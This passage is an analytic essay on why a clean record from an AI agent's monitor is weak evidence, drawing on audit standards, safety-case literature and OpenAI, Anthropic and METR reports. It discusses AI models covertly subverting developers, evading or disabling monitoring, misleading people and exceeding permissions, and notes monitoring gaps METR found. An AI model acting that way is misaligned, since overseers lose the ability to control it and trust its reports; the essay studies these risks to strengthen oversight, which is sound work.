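Financial auditors also have to judge many transactions from records that somebody else produced. ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence, has long given them rules of thumb for this. Evidence from an independent source outside the company is more reliable than evidence the company generates itself. Internal evidence is more reliable when the company's controls over it work well, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly or by inference.

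For the $686 refund, these rules would rank the bank's confirmation first and the airline's payment database second. A monitor's verdict would rank lower because it is inferred from a log that the airline's own system produced, and the agent's closing message would rank last. Auditors must also test whether the information they use from the company is accurate and complete, which for an agent means testing whether the log contains every action.

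Auditing even has a close equivalent of the clean verdict. An auditor may write to a company's customers and ask them to reply only if they disagree with the balance shown. ISA 505, the standard on confirmations from third parties, calls this a negative confirmation and treats it as less persuasive than a request that everyone must answer, since silence may mean that the customer never opened the letter. Auditors may rely on it as their only direct test of the balances if all of these hold:

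- They have assessed the risk of a serious misstatement as low and have evidence that the company's controls work.
- The balances are numerous, small and similar.
- They expect very few exceptions.
- They have no reason to think that people will ignore the letters.

Clean verdicts on an agent's lookups could meet similar conditions if someone had tested the monitor. Those on large refunds with a 23% error rate would fail most of the conditions, even though the verify-or-not rule led to the same decision in both cases.

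### Safety cases

Someone has to explain why the results from a monitor, a set of state checks and an audit are, taken together, enough to support a conclusion. In several industries, engineers write this explanation as a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. A safety case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

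The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents that following prescribed design rules had not prevented. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases can create false assurance.

The same form suits ordinary claims about correctness, where engineers usually call it an assurance case. Suppose the airline wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds are still wrong a day after the agent issues them.

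| What has to be true | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The log contains every refund | Daily comparison with the bank's records |
| The refund rules say what the airline means | Worked examples that finance staff have approved |
| Each refund follows the rules | A program that recalculates the amount and queries the database |
| The agent did not skip steps such as the identity check | A monitor, with its recall measured on a random sample |
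| Staff correct failures within a day | Response times, including for planted errors |

The monitor supports one of the five rows. If its recall proved poor, the airline would know which part of the argument had weakened and could look for other evidence to support it.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments a developer could make about catastrophic risk into four categories. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures may be strong enough to prevent one, or the system may be trustworthy even though it could cause harm. The fourth category applies to much more powerful systems, for which people might defer to other AI systems that have proved to be credible advisers. Monitoring is mainly a control measure, although a clean record can also be some evidence of trustworthiness.

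In an illustrative safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the developer argues that the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million per year because the system is unable to cause one. No monitoring record could establish this, since by the rule of three it would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. The only realistic support is an argument about what the system can't do. Monitoring is part of the case's scope, and the case holds only while an AI assistant watches for misuse and reports it to a member of staff. A case of this kind doesn't cover traffic on which monitoring has stopped or never ran, as in OpenAI's evaluations before the Hugging Face break-in.

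### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

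OpenAI's November statement on managing risk names four protections: aligning the model, isolating it in a sandbox, blocking dangerous actions, and monitoring. It emphasises containment during research, and alignment testing and close monitoring of the model's behaviour during internal use. A sandbox or a block limits what an agent can do even if no monitor flags the action, so a case that includes them depends less on the monitor's recall.

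The outside assessments that OpenAI announced on 16 November are meant to complement its safety cases, according to a passage that thezvi quotes. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that they will examine its monitoring systems as well as the models' alignment and other safeguards. Apollo Research will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions.
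- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These four claims are not independent. The evidence that models have not attempted subversion is mostly that nobody has found an attempt, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely an attempt would be to be found. If Apollo concluded that reasoning about subversion would often escape detection, the claim about internal use would lose most of its support as well. The claim about training depends less on detection, because Apollo can examine what the training rewarded without having to find a model attempting subversion.

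Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Auditors also collect written statements from a company's managers, but under their standards these aren't sufficient evidence on their own.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out most of the method. In their view, these researchers call a system safe to deploy because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at that point. The safety of an aircraft engine comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development rather than from the absence of crashes in test flights.

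This objection applies to monitoring, since "we watched it and found nothing" is the kind of argument they criticise. In their approach, developers first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it less likely or less severe, and then document the risk that remains. A named person or organisation decides whether to accept that risk. For the airline, eliminating the hazard might mean removing the agent's ability to delete bookings. Monitoring would come later, to deal with any hazards the design couldn't remove.

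Feakins and colleagues also object to claims that cite evidence without arguing why it supports them. One published framework cites test results as direct support for the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but it also needs an argument that explains why those tests would have revealed the risk. A claim that an agent is correct because its monitor flagged nothing would also need an argument, covering which actions the monitor covers, what share of errors it catches, and what the record contains.

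They also warn of "paper safety", where people write the case to confirm a decision they have already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is a reasonable description of good practice, but it doesn't show that companies under commercial pressure would follow it, and the developer would still be the one writing the case.

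The complaint about deployment applies less to OpenAI's September guidelines, which concern training runs. Some of what aviation relies on may also not transfer to AI. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from older industries to struggle with AI systems, because their behaviour is uncertain and varies from run to run. An engineer can calculate how a turbine blade will wear, but nobody can yet calculate from a model's training whether it will issue a wrong refund. Until that changes, AI developers will have to rely more on observation than aircraft makers do.

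### What Anthropic's argument rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case in form. Its section on misalignment argues through a series of numbered claims. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then makes claims about what the models are inclined to do, including that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and present in all situations.

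Safeguards, including monitoring of internal use, come in only after that. Anthropic claims they are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown misalignment that is present everywhere. The order is sensible because the safeguards matter only if the earlier claims are wrong. But the company would then be relying on a monitor to catch a kind of misbehaviour that its own tests had missed.

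Diario TI reports that METR's October review agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. METR pointed to areas with reduced monitoring coverage, simple ways of disabling the monitoring, and human review that ran days behind. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

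An argument from limited capabilities stops holding as models become more capable. Suppose a model has a 0.01% chance of causing a disaster without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 55% of attempts, the end-to-end figure from the running example. The remaining risk is then 0.0045%. If a more capable model has a 1% chance and the safeguards stay the same, the remaining risk is a hundred times higher. The safeguards would have to stop 99.55% of attempts to bring it back to 0.0045%.

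The capability argument may already have a smaller margin than it did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers a different danger, that AI systems speed up AI research. Using extensive non-public data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for that danger. Crossing it would be a reason to find out how good the monitoring is before the argument has to depend on it, though it would not show that the models can evade monitoring.

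### What has to be added to a clean record

| Claim | What monitoring alone supports | What must be added |
|---|---|---|
| This refund is correct | A lower chance of error, such as 5.9% instead of 23%, if the recall on refunds is about right | A database lookup against an independently calculated amount |
| The agent kept an exact rule, such as no refund before approval | The whole claim, if a program checks a complete log | Evidence that the log is complete and that the rule says what the airline means |
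| The agent misled nobody and stayed within its permissions | A fairly strong case, if such misconduct shows in the record and the monitor is good at recognising it | Recall measured on that kind of misconduct, and a second review that leaves out the agent's own reasoning |
| Fewer than 1 action in 1,000 is wrong | An upper bound, if people check every flag and know the recall | Direct checks of a random sample, about 3,000 actions if none of them is wrong |
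| The refund policy itself is right | Nothing | The judgement of people who know what the policy is for |
| The agent's next version will be as reliable | Very little | New measurements of both the agent and the monitor |
| The agent will not cause a catastrophe | Very little, because such events are rare and an agent might choose actions that the monitor misses | Limits on what the agent can do, tests of its capabilities, and an argument that connects them |
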